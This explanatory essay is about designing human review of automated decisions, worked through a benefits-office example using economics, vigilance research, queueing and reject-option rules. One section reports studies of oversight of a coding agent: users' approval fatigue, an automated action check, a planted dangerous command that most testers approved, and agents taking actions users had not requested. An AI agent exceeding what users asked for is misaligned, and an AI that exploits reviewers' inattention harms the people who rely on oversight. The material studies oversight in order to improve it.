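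For the benefits office, a new plan might mean a new rule. Suppose that five claims a day come from tenants who earn part of their wages in tips, and that writing and testing a rule for tips takes 2,400 minutes of reviewers' time, the whole attention budget for one day. The rule would save 60 minutes a day, so it would make up the time spent on it in 40 working days, unless the law changed first. The office could also improve the data at intake, with an online form that rejects an unreadable payslip while the tenant still has the original at hand. Suppose this prevents 60 of the 90 referrals for missing documents. Some tenants who cannot satisfy the form will give up, and their claims will disappear from the count of exceptions just as the successful ones do, so the office should also count abandoned applications.

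Lateral relations let people who share a problem settle it between themselves. In Galbraith's example, a foreman with a problem on the shop floor telephones the design engineer without involving a manager. Where a telephone call isn't enough, an organisation can appoint liaison staff, set up task forces and permanent teams, or even adopt a matrix structure, in which people answer to two managers. All of this takes discussion time, and the more formal versions also require salaries for coordinators.

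When the council and a housing association disagree about who lives at an address, the reviewer could telephone the clerk who keeps the association's record. Alternatively, the system could send the association the question and settle perhaps 20 of the 30 conflicting claims once it replies. This would save the reviewers time but shift some of the work to the association's staff, who may have a backlog of their own.

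The intake form, the narrow tolerance and the direct queries would together reduce the number of claims reviewers handle by 100. The remaining 200 would use the entire attention budget, so reviewers would have no spare capacity on a busy day.

### How many cases one person can support

The economist Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000) gives a mathematical model of management by exception. If people knew who could solve each problem, they could send it straight to that person. Because this is hard to know, it is efficient for production workers to learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. The workers avoid learning things they would rarely use, and the specialists apply their rarer knowledge to problems from many workers.

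This gives a formula for the size of a team. Let *h* be the share of a helper's time that one question takes, and *q* the share of problems that workers pass on. Each worker handles one problem in the period and so uses *hq* of the helper's time on average, which means one helper can serve 1/(*hq*) workers.

In the benefits office, the system does the worker's job, and each claim counts as one worker's problem. A twelve-minute review takes 0.04 of a reviewer's 300 minutes, so *h* is 0.04. If the system passes on 10 per cent of claims, one reviewer can support 1/(0.04 × 0.10), or 250 claims a day, and eight reviewers can support all 2,000. If an improved system passed on only 5 per cent and reviews still took twelve minutes, each reviewer could support 500. But if the remaining claims took 24 minutes each, *h* would double to 0.08 and each reviewer could again support only 250. The office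 would refer 100 claims instead of 200, but reviewing them would take the same 2,400 minutes.

Settling the quick claims automatically cannot fully explain this. Suppose 100 of the original 200 claims took 6 minutes each and the other 100 took 18. Once the system settled the quick claims, the average review would rise from 12 minutes to 18, but reviewers would still save 600 minutes, a quarter of their time. The saving disappears only if the slow claims start to take 24 minutes each. That could happen if reviewers have to reconstruct what the system has already done to a file, or if they have lost the familiarity they gained from ordinary claims. An office can check whether claims are taking longer by timing the same type of claim before and after the change. The average for all referrals won't show this, because it rises when the quick claims are removed even if the remaining ones take no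 longer.

*Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey of economic research that uses such models, reports that early empirical work had confirmed many of the models' more important implications. Garicano had founded the literature he was reviewing. That literature covers topics such as firms' growth, wage inequality and trade. It gives some support to the idea that organisations reserve their experts for exceptions, but it doesn't supply values of *h* for casework.

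### When AI joins the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to a model of this kind. Each person has knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, and each problem has a difficulty drawn evenly from the same range. A person solves any problem whose difficulty is below her knowledge, so *z* is the share of problems she can solve alone. Workers who fail can ask a "solver", who spends a fraction *h* of her time on each question, whether or not she knows the answer. One solver can therefore support *n* workers with knowledge *z*, where *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1. This is the earlier formula with 1 − *z* as the share passed on.

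All AI agents in the model have the same knowledge. A firm can use them as workers helped by a person or as solvers that help people, but it never uses them as both at once, because an AI solver would have no knowledge that the AI worker lacked. This is a reason for caution if an office plans to refer its system's failures to another copy of the same system, though two runs of a real language model can give different answers.

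In one example from Ide and Talamàs, a question takes half of the human solver's time and the AI can solve 42.5 per cent of problems, so one solver can support about 3.5 AI workers. In another, the AI can solve 85 per cent, and one solver can support about 13.

The effect on people depends on how much the AI knows and what it may do:

- A "basic" autonomous AI has the knowledge of someone who was a worker before AI arrived. It takes over routine work and draws some human workers into solving. The most knowledgeable solvers switch to helping the AI, so the people who remain workers get less knowledgeable helpers and solve fewer problems.
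- An "advanced" autonomous AI has the knowledge of a former solver. It makes expert help cheap and pushes some human solvers back into routine work. The least knowledgeable people gain from its help.
- A non-autonomous AI can only advise. It benefits the least knowledgeable people more than autonomous AI does, because it helps them without competing for their work. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

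In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous than with non-autonomous AI, because autonomous AI can do routine work for them. People whose knowledge equals the AI's always lose when it is autonomous. Ide and Talamàs cite studies in which AI assistants mostly helped less skilled workers, and evidence that postings for entry-level office jobs fell after the release of ChatGPT. Both fit the model. They also point to reorganisations in law and banking, but describe the first set as anecdotal evidence, and they call for studies that separate AI that advises from AI that does the work.

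The result "higher output with autonomy" does not show that an office should remove its human approvals. In the model, non-autonomous AI is the same technology with some uses forbidden, and because the market is efficient, forbidding a productive use can only lower output. The worst outcome in the model is a failed attempt that produces nothing. Mistakenly refusing a tenant her rent is worse than producing nothing, and a model that leaves out such harmful mistakes cannot show the value of a person who prevents them.

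Ide and Talamàs also assume that everyone's knowledge is observable and that a question always takes the same time, which rules out the doubling from 12 to 24 minutes. They assume that computing power is abundant compared with human time, but that there is still more work than people and AI together can do. A benefits office cannot create more claims for its staff, so it more closely resembles an extension of the model in which computing power exceeds the available work. In that extension, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems the AI cannot solve.

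In the main model, a firm has at most two layers, so a worker can pass on a problem only once. Consider a worker who can solve 80 per cent of problems and an AI that can solve 85 per cent. The AI can help with only 5 of every 20 problems she can't solve, while a colleague who can solve 95 per cent can help with 15. She does better to ask the colleague, even if the AI is free. If she could ask both in turn, she would try the AI first, and Ide and Talamàs argue that their main contrast between autonomous and non-autonomous AI would still hold. The example gives an office a reason to judge any helper by its success on the cases that reach it, which may be far below its success on all cases.

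The calculation works because the model places knowledge on a single scale, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. The benefits office does not fit this pattern, because its system is better than the reviewers in band A and worse in band C. *The Turing Valley* (2024) covers such cases with a model in which knowledge has two dimensions, so there is no single ranking of people and AI.

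Referral then brings two gains that are impossible on a single scale. First, the system's attempt screens the problems, and those it fails on may suit a person particularly well. In the benefits office, band C contains many such claims. Second, combining the system's work with a person's can settle claims that neither could settle alone. For example, a claim might require someone to reconcile a year of irregular payslips and also to understand an arrangement between relatives. The system may be able to do only the first and the reviewer only the second, but together they can settle the claim.

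### Exceptions that nobody notices

Galbraith's employee refers a problem because she can see that no rule covers it or that she will miss a target. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an unsolved problem produces no output, so the worker always knows when to ask. A system that has learned from past decisions can produce an answer for every claim, so it gives no signal when an answer is wrong. If the benefits office refers bands C and D, the system will still make 42 errors a day in bands A and B, and none of them will appear as an exception.

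The formula for team size becomes misleading when this happens. Suppose a system settles 90 per cent of claims correctly but recognises only half of its failures. It refers 5 per cent of claims instead of 10, so at twelve minutes a review each reviewer can apparently support 500 claims instead of 250. Even if the reviewers decide every referred claim correctly, the office gets 100 of its 2,000 claims wrong each day. Its referral figures are the same as those of a system that settles 95 per cent of claims correctly and recognises all its failures.

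A fall in referrals is therefore an improvement only if the claims that no longer reach a person are being decided correctly. The office can check this by examining a sample of them. It should also do so after applying any of Galbraith's remedies, since a wider tolerance or a new rule lets through claims that a reviewer would previously have seen. A new rule for tips, for instance, may let through the claim of a tenant whose "tips" are really regular payments from a second employer.

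### Cases that more data will not settle

Most of Galbraith's remedies do little for the 40 claims from unusual households. These claims are equivocal, meaning that the staff already have the facts but disagree about how to interpret them. Managers often face the same difficulty. Daft and Lengel cite a study by Henry Mintzberg and colleagues of 25 organisational decisions. In many of them, managers had no defined set of alternatives to collect information about.

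Better data at intake may even make such claims harder to decide. Suppose the office asks tenants how many nights a week a partner stays, who pays for food and whose name is on the electricity bill. A reviewer who cares about shared money and one who cares about shared nights will each find more support for the view they already held.

Lateral relations come closest of Galbraith's remedies to what is needed, provided that people use them to agree on a meaning and not just to exchange facts. Daft and Lengel report earlier research in which managers preferred to talk face to face when a message was equivocal and to write when it was clear. If all eight reviewers met for half an hour to discuss what counts as living together, the meeting would take 240 minutes of their combined time, in which they could have done 20 reviews. If they agreed on a definition and someone with the authority to approve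 it did so, the system could apply it to many of the 40 claims from then on.

Without that agreement, the office could still reduce referrals by training its system on the reviewers' past decisions. The system would probably learn the interpretation they had applied most often and use it with apparent certainty. The 40 claims would stop reaching the reviewers even though the reviewers still disagreed about them.

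## Measure how much attention the reviewers have

So far we have assumed that the benefits office has an attention budget of 2,400 minutes a day and that each review takes twelve minutes. A real office has to measure both figures, and both change with the work it sends to its reviewers.

### Estimating the budget

The designer should count only the reviewers who are working that day. Suppose each works 450 minutes and spends 60 on general enquiries, 60 on letters and meetings, and 30 on breaks. That leaves 300 minutes for examining claims. If one of the eight reviewers is on leave, the budget falls to 2,100 minutes, or 175 reviews.

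Software can help measure the time per review. It records when each reviewer enters a decision, and the gap between two decisions shows roughly how long the later one took. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used such records for 360 specialists who read breast X-rays in England's screening programme. To separate breaks from reviews, the researchers chose a cut-off of 20 minutes without a decision, then checked whether their results held for cut-offs from 10 minutes to eight hours.

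The specialists took a median of 36 seconds per woman but a mean of 69, because a minority of cases took much longer than the rest. Managers should therefore budget time using the mean, since the median would allow two hours for 200 cases that take almost four.

These records show how long reviewers take, which may be less than a careful review needs. If staff have been rushing through a backlog for months, the office will conclude that eight minutes is normal and base its plans on rushed reviews. The office should time a sample of reviews and check whether the decisions were right.

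Reviewers' time can also be the largest running cost of an automated system. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of an AI agent that does customer-service work in banking, while payments for the AI model make up only 20 to 25 per cent. On those figures, halving the time people spend on oversight would save about 35 per cent of the variable cost, compared with 10 to 12.5 per cent from halving the price of the model. McKinsey gives no method for the estimate, and it advises companies on this kind of project, so the figure is best taken as a rough indication for one industry. A later McKinsey report, summarised in The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, repeats the estimate and suggests checking samples of the output instead of all of it,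 but cautions that in regulated work this is a decision about risk as well as efficiency.

### Long sessions

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which Royal Air Force observers watched a clock-like dial for two hours and reported the rare moments when its hand jumped two steps instead of one. After about half an hour they began to miss more of these double jumps, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. It reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

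Researchers still dispute why reviewers catch fewer errors late in a session. A reviewer may have become worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones, or she may want stronger grounds before she objects. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains how false alarms, which here are objections to correct decisions, can separate the two. She will miss more errors in either case, but she will raise more false alarms if she has become worse at telling decisions apart and fewer if she has only become more reluctant to object. An office that counts only missed errors can't tell which has happened.

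Most of this research took place in laboratories, where nobody's life depended on the result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked for the same decline in real work, using the records of more than a million women. Specialists who examined as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break showed no measurable fall in the share of cancers they detected. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66 per cent at the start of a session to 3.24 per cent at the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds a case to 55.1.

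The data came from a trial in which, for half the women, two specialists read each batch in opposite orders. Callbacks fell over the session for both, so easier cases at the end of the batch can't explain the improvement.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, was less reassuring. Over the first 100 cases, cancer detections fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, about 5 per cent, and false callbacks fell by 10 per 1,000. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think specialists in both countries became more reluctant to call women back as a session went on, and that this reduced detections in Norway because specialists there started from a different standard.

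A benefits claim is more like an X-ray than a radar signal, because it stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished. She can also choose when to take a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that both conditions help explain why they found no decline, but they warn against assuming the same of other work. Their specialists spent about a minute on each case, rather than twelve. The office has little reason to impose a break every half hour, but it should compare decisions from early and late in the day, including cases where reviewers wrongly changed a correct decision.

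### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This is a problem for any office whose software is usually right, because its reviewers are looking for rare errors.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at an American hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 specialists, slowly enough that only about 1 case in 100 had cancer. The specialists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30 per cent. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, so half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12 per cent of the cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during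 normal screening, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

The X-rays were the same, but the settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The specialists knew that the single sitting was an experiment, and no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. The researchers could not have run both conditions in the clinic, because specialists would have noticed if half their patients had cancer. Laboratory experiments, which can hold the setting constant, also show the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

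The effect does not appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which rare lesions were missed no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. All of this research concerns finding something in an image, so the figures may not apply to a file of payslips, but it is reasonable to expect some effect in the same direction.

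In the benefits office, the system gets 20 per cent of band C claims wrong, so a reviewer who examines 25 of them a day will see about five wrong decisions. If a better system got only 2 per cent wrong, she would see one about every two days. Her old error rate of 8 per cent might then no longer apply.

The effect has been hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods in the laboratory, including making people search more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only one method improved the detection of rare targets: mixing in short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on whether people had been right. It also produced more false alarms. An office could do something similar with planted test cases. It can also avoid part of the problem by not sending reviewers large numbers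 of claims that are almost certainly right.

### Repeated requests for approval

People who receive many warnings, nearly all of them false, tend to stop reading them properly. Hospital staff and security analysts call this alarm fatigue. It resembles the low-prevalence effect, except that the warnings also keep interrupting the reviewer and requiring a response.

Software that writes and runs code provides a good deal of data on reviewers' attention. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, works on the user's computer and used to ask permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the acceptance rate at 97 per cent.

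An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review. If 97 per cent of the commands were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 per cent of them. A perfect reviewer of band B claims would likewise approve 94 per cent, because the system gets 6 per cent wrong. The office has to compare the approval rate with an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong.

Users switch the requests off, which is better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request. The rule covered every command for 5 per cent of users, and was broad enough to have almost the same effect for another 43 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off altogether.

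### A test with one dangerous command

Anthropic then tested whether people would notice a request they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run even if the tester approved it.

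Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. Anthropic's automated check, a program that evaluates each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that people approved 800 of the commands the check blocked and blocked 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
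|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the check could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is six more than the check alone would have stopped, out of over a thousand commands.

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5 per cent. At their overall rate of 13.6 per cent, they would have caught about 16. So the testers did worst where their help was most needed, presumably because some commands look harmless to everyone. An average error rate conceals this overlap between human and machine errors. The figure of 943 also assumes that people would behave the same way if they knew about the check. They might rely on it to do the work, or they might pay more attention if it reduced the number of requests they saw.

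Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. That fits alarm fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, so the testers who had answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because more than four testers in five approved the command even early in a session.

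The 13.6 per cent figure may not be a good estimate of how careful people are in general. The testers worked in a study environment, not on their own code, and had nothing to lose if something went wrong. Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in showing that the check outperforms its customers. Its comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

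The earlier article fills part of that gap. Anthropic ran an earlier version of the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, and the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them. The same version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 11 per cent in the experiment with testers. Anthropic warned then that the check could not replace careful human review of critical systems, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

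Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety monitoring had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that used the check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users who choose manual approval may do different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

Another of the company's comparisons seems to favour giving people fewer, larger decisions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed but only 3 per cent of single requests. People may well read a plan more carefully, but they may also reject one because they would prefer a different design, not because they caught a dangerous mistake. To separate these explanations, someone would have to put known errors into plans and count how many people found them.

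The experiment gives the benefits office reason to be wary of asking reviewers to approve decisions in passing. It did not test reviewers who spend twelve minutes on a file while doing nothing else, so it gives no reason to think their careful reviews are worthless.

### When more referrals make things worse

If each request tires the reviewer, a request about a harmless case makes her more likely to miss a harmful one later. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how referring more cases to reviewers could therefore make an office less safe.

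Turan took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 83 of them as needing either approval or a block. Software gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, and the simulation referred every action that scored at or above a chosen threshold. The rest went ahead unseen. A simulated reviewer then caught dangerous actions with probability

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*)),

where *l* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the number she can do before she tires. She is perfect up to *C*, loses two percentage points with each further review, and never falls below 20 per cent. With *C* at 25, she would catch half the dangerous actions at her 50th review and one in five from her 65th.

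Suppose 10 of 25 referrals are dangerous actions, and the reviewer catches them all. If the office adds 40 harmless referrals and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among the 65, her average chance of catching each one falls to about 75 per cent, and two or three get through.

When the software refers fewer decisions to reviewers, it lets more danger through unreviewed. Turan varied the threshold to find the best balance.

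| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to refer | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The actions were deliberately difficult and the labels were one person's judgement, so the percentages describe only this set of actions. Turan claims only that safety rises with referral up to a point and then falls.

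The available evidence on people doesn't match the curve. English X-ray specialists showed no decline in detection over 200 cases. Anthropic's testers did decline, but they started at 17 per cent, not 100. Extra requests can do less damage to the performance of a reviewer who is poor from the start, and they only take up the time of one who doesn't tire.

The result also depends on the order of the work. In Turan's formula, each review affects only later reviews. If the reviewer could take the actions from highest to lowest risk, extra referrals at the end of the queue would never reduce what she had already caught, and she would still catch at least one in five of any dangerous actions among them. A coding agent needs answers as it works, so its user usually can't sort the requests. A benefits office can easily protect against this kind of harm by sorting its claims each morning, if its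 risk scores are reasonably accurate.

### Hurried reviews

When too many claims arrive, reviewers can spend less time on each. There is less evidence on how this affects professional decisions than on the effects of long sessions. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who looked for simulated threats in X-ray images. Performance showed little sign of declining over time when the flow of bags was low or moderate, but it did decline when the flow was high. The study suggests that workload and fatigue make each other worse, but it is too small to show by how much.

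The researchers' model of the Norwegian X-ray data attributed only 17 per cent of the fall in cancer detections over a session to faster reading. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that English specialists took longer over each case, which may be why speeding up harmed their performance less.

The benefits office can at least calculate how much accuracy it could lose before shorter reviews led to more errors overall. With twelve-minute reviews, it can examine the 200 claims of band C and avoid 24 errors. With eight-minute reviews, it could also examine the 100 claims of band D and avoid another 5 errors, if reviewers stayed as accurate as before. But if shorter reviews raised their error rate by two percentage points in both bands, they would make 6 more errors across the 300 claims, which is more than the 5 avoided by adding band D. Before shortening reviews, the office should have reviewers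 decide comparable claims at both speeds. A difference of two percentage points would take several thousand claims to detect reliably, so if the office can't run a test that large, the longer review is the safer choice.

### Queues near full use

Reviewers often start to hurry when a backlog forms, which can happen even when they have enough time on average. In the previous section, the office's changes reduced referrals to 200 a day, exactly as many as eight reviewers can examine. That plan would fail because claims don't arrive evenly and some take much longer than others. When few claims come in, reviewers run out of work, and they can't save the unused time for a busy afternoon.

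The standard formula for a single queue shows how much spare time matters. Let *u* be the share of the reviewers' capacity that arriving claims use. If claims arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average, the average number waiting is *u*²/(1 − *u*). The formula treats the eight reviewers as one very fast reviewer who finishes a claim every minute and a half. The last column is simply the time needed to clear 20 extra claims with the leftover capacity.

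| Claims referred a day | Capacity in use | Average number waiting | Average wait, in working time | Time to clear 20 extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80% | 3 | 6 minutes | Half a day |
| 190 | 95% | 18 | 29 minutes | 2 days |
| 198 | 99% | 98 | 2 hours 29 minutes | 10 days |

Raising referrals from 190 to 198 a day lengthens the average queue by 80 claims. At 200 a day, the queue keeps growing, so the formula gives no average.

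These are long-run averages, and at 99 per cent use the queue would take months to reach its average. Eight separate reviewers would have slightly fewer claims waiting than one fast reviewer, though the difference almost disappears near full use. The queue would be half as long if every review took the same time, and longer if claims arrived in a rush after a rent increase. In all these cases, the queue would still grow steeply as spare capacity ran out.

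When AI agents generate the requests, the number arriving can also increase much faster than an office can hire reviewers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to plan for failures such as oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene.

The office might therefore plan for 180 referrals a day, or 90 per cent of capacity, which would leave about eight claims waiting on average. The 20 reviews it gives up would have avoided 2.4 errors a day in band C. The reviewers can use 192 of the 240 spare minutes for the two practice claims each of them does a day to keep up their skills. On a busy day, they can put these off until the queue has cleared.

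## Choose which cases go to a person

The benefits office can carefully review about 200 of its 2,000 daily claims, so it needs a rule for choosing them. It can reasonably start with the claims the system is most likely to get wrong, but it should also consider how often reviewers get those same claims wrong and how long they take. The calculations below use all 200 reviews, without setting aside the reserve for busy days.

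### Chow's rule

Referral by the chance of error goes back to research on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a machine that may decline to classify an item. Declining has a cost, and so does a mistake, and the machine should decline when the expected cost of its best answer is the higher of the two. If *s* is the system's chance of error, *c* the cost of a referral and *L* the loss from a wrong decision, the system should refer a case when

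*s* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose a review costs the benefits office £10 in staff time and a wrong decision does £500 of harm on average. The threshold is then 2 per cent. Bands B, C and D are above it, so under Chow's rule the office would refer 800 claims a day. Reviewing them would take 9,600 minutes, four times the attention budget.

When there are only two possible answers, the rule refers cases whose probability falls in a middle range. In an example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a referral is a fifth as bad as an error. With that ratio, the benefits system would pay a claim if the chance that the tenant qualifies were above 80 per cent, refuse it below 20 per cent and refer it in between. It would not need an exact probability, because it would pay the claim at either 88 or 96 per cent.

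Many offices could not say how much a referral should weigh against an error, since reviewers' minutes and a tenant's hardship have no common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared Chow's formulation, which requires that weighting, with two that don't. A designer can limit the error rate among the decisions the system keeps and refer as few cases as possible, or fix the share of cases the system keeps and minimize the error rate among them. Franc and his colleagues proved that the same form of rule is optimal for all three problems: refer every case above some level of expected loss, keep every case below it, and if necessary choose at random among the cases exactly at that level.

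If the benefits office limited the system's errors to 3 per cent of the claims it decides, the office would have to refer 248 claims, all of band D and 148 from band C. If the office instead fixes referrals at 200, it refers all of band D and half of band C, and the system gets 3.4 per cent of the remaining 1,800 claims wrong.

### The gain from review

All of these rules depend on the system's errors and leave out what happens to a claim after referral. Careful reviewers get 35 per cent of band D wrong, so referring the whole band takes 1,200 minutes of work and only reduces the number of errors from 40 to 35.

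The gain from review is the expected loss avoided when a reviewer, not the system, decides a case. If *r* is the reviewer's chance of error,

gain = *L* × (*s* − *r*) − *c*.

With a loss of £500 per error and a cost of £10 per review, the four bands look like this.

| Band | System wrong | Reviewer wrong | Loss avoided per review | Gain after the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3% | −£10 | −£20 |
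| B | 6% | 5% | £5 | −£5 |
| C | 20% | 8% | £60 | £50 |
| D | 40% | 35% | £25 | £15 |

Chow's rule would refer 800 claims, but only the 300 in bands C and D are worth a review. If reviewers never made mistakes, *r* would be zero and the formula would reduce to Chow's rule. If they made mistakes equally often on every kind of claim, Chow's rule would still work with the threshold raised by their error rate. It picks the wrong claims when reviewers are much better at some kinds than at others, as they usually are.

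The formula also treats every mistake on a claim as equally harmful. Suppose wrongly refusing a tenant does £900 of harm and wrongly paying one does £100. If the system proposes to refuse a claim and has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected loss is £90. A reviewer would wrongly refuse such a claim 2 per cent of the time and wrongly pay it 6 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of £24. She is wrong almost as often as the system, but most of her mistakes are wrongful payments, which are less harmful, so the review avoids £66 of expected loss. When the two kinds of error differ this much in harm, the office should compare expected losses instead of using the formula.

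### Ranking claims when time is short

The 300 claims with a positive gain would take 3,600 minutes to review, but the office has only 2,400. It pays its eight reviewers the same whatever they examine, so reviewing one claim uses time they could spend on another rather than an extra £10. The office should therefore leave the £10 out of the calculation, divide the loss each review avoids by the minutes it takes, and refer claims from the highest figure down. It should stop when the minutes run out or when further reviews would do harm.

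Each minute of review avoids £5 of loss in band C, about £2.10 in band D and £0.42 in band B. The office therefore spends its whole budget on band C. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing 200 claims.

| Choice of claims | Errors by the system | Errors by reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 122 | 0 | 122 |
| 200 at random | 110 | 11 | 121 |
| Most uncertain first (band D, then half of C) | 62 | 43 | 105 |
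| Greatest gain first (all of band C) | 82 | 16 | 98 |

Referring claims at random avoids almost no errors because 120 of the 200 claims come from band A, where reviewers do worse than the system. Referring the most uncertain claims avoids 17 errors, and referring by gain avoids 24 with the same staff and software.

The table also shows that an office could choose the wrong rule if it looked only at the system's error rate. The system gets 3.4 per cent of its own decisions wrong when the most uncertain claims go to reviewers, compared with 4.6 per cent when band C goes to them. But sending reviewers the most uncertain claims produces seven more errors a day in total.

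The stakes can change which band the office should review first. If a wrong decision in band D does five times as much harm as one elsewhere, a review there avoids £125 of expected loss, against £60 in band C, so band D comes first. The office would review all of it and use the remaining time for half of band C. But if band D claims also take 30 minutes each, reviewing them avoids only about £4.20 of loss a minute, and band C leads again at £5. Band D comes first only if its reviews take less than 25 minutes each. An office that ranks claims by seriousness alone would ignore review time, and its reviewers could spend all day on 80 serious claims and leave 200 others unread.

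### What one more minute is worth

Once the office has ranked its claims, it can also work out how much extra time would reduce errors. It finishes band C after 2,400 minutes, so an extra minute would go to band D, where avoiding one error takes 240 minutes. Losing a minute would add more errors than gaining one would avoid, because the office would have to give up part of a band C review, and avoiding one error in that band takes only 100 minutes.

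A ninth reviewer could examine 25 claims from band D and avoid 1.25 errors a day. At £500 per error, that would save £625 and cost £250 in staff time, and the same holds for the next three reviewers. A thirteenth would have only band B left, where 25 reviews avoid a quarter of an error, saving £125, half the cost of the reviewer's time. With 32 reviewers, the office could cover bands B, C and D and reduce errors to 88 a day. Sending band A to people as well would raise them to 112.

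Economists call the value of a little more of a scarce resource its shadow price. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) uses shadow prices to describe the best way to assign cases to people and AI models that can each take a fixed share. Each case goes to the person or model with the highest chance of getting it right, after subtracting the shadow price of their capacity. In the benefits office, any shadow price between 5 and 12 percentage points for a reviewer's time would send band C to reviewers and leave everything else with the system.

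A threshold like this is useful when claims have to be routed as they arrive, because the office can't rank claims it hasn't received yet. The office sets the threshold using data from recent days, refers each claim whose gain from review exceeds it, and raises it if reviewers fall behind.

### Long reviews or many reviews

So far we have assumed that every review takes a fixed amount of time. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) let the designer choose both which cases the system decides alone and how to divide a fixed budget of human effort among the rest, given that people's errors depend on how much effort each case gets.

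They tested the idea on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect damage from diabetes. Dividing the photographs between the algorithm and doctors gave an error rate of about 3.5 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for the algorithm alone and 5.5 per cent for doctors alone. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40 per cent of the photographs, but its error rate on a small group was far above its average. Automating the easy photographs also freed doctors' time, so several doctors could judge each of the rest.

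Raghu and colleagues could measure that second benefit because several doctors had already graded each photograph in the test set. They did not observe doctors working under the arrangement, and the comparison doesn't show whether the same doctors would do as well on a day of only hard cases. But choosing cases by even a crude measure of the algorithm's uncertainty gave better results than full automation, and predicting the algorithm's and the doctors' errors separately improved results further.

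The benefits office could instead spread its 2,400 minutes across all 800 claims in bands B, C and D, at three minutes each. A manager could then report that a person had seen every doubtful claim. Suppose reviewers working at that speed get 6 per cent of band B claims wrong, 16 per cent of band C and 40 per cent of band D.

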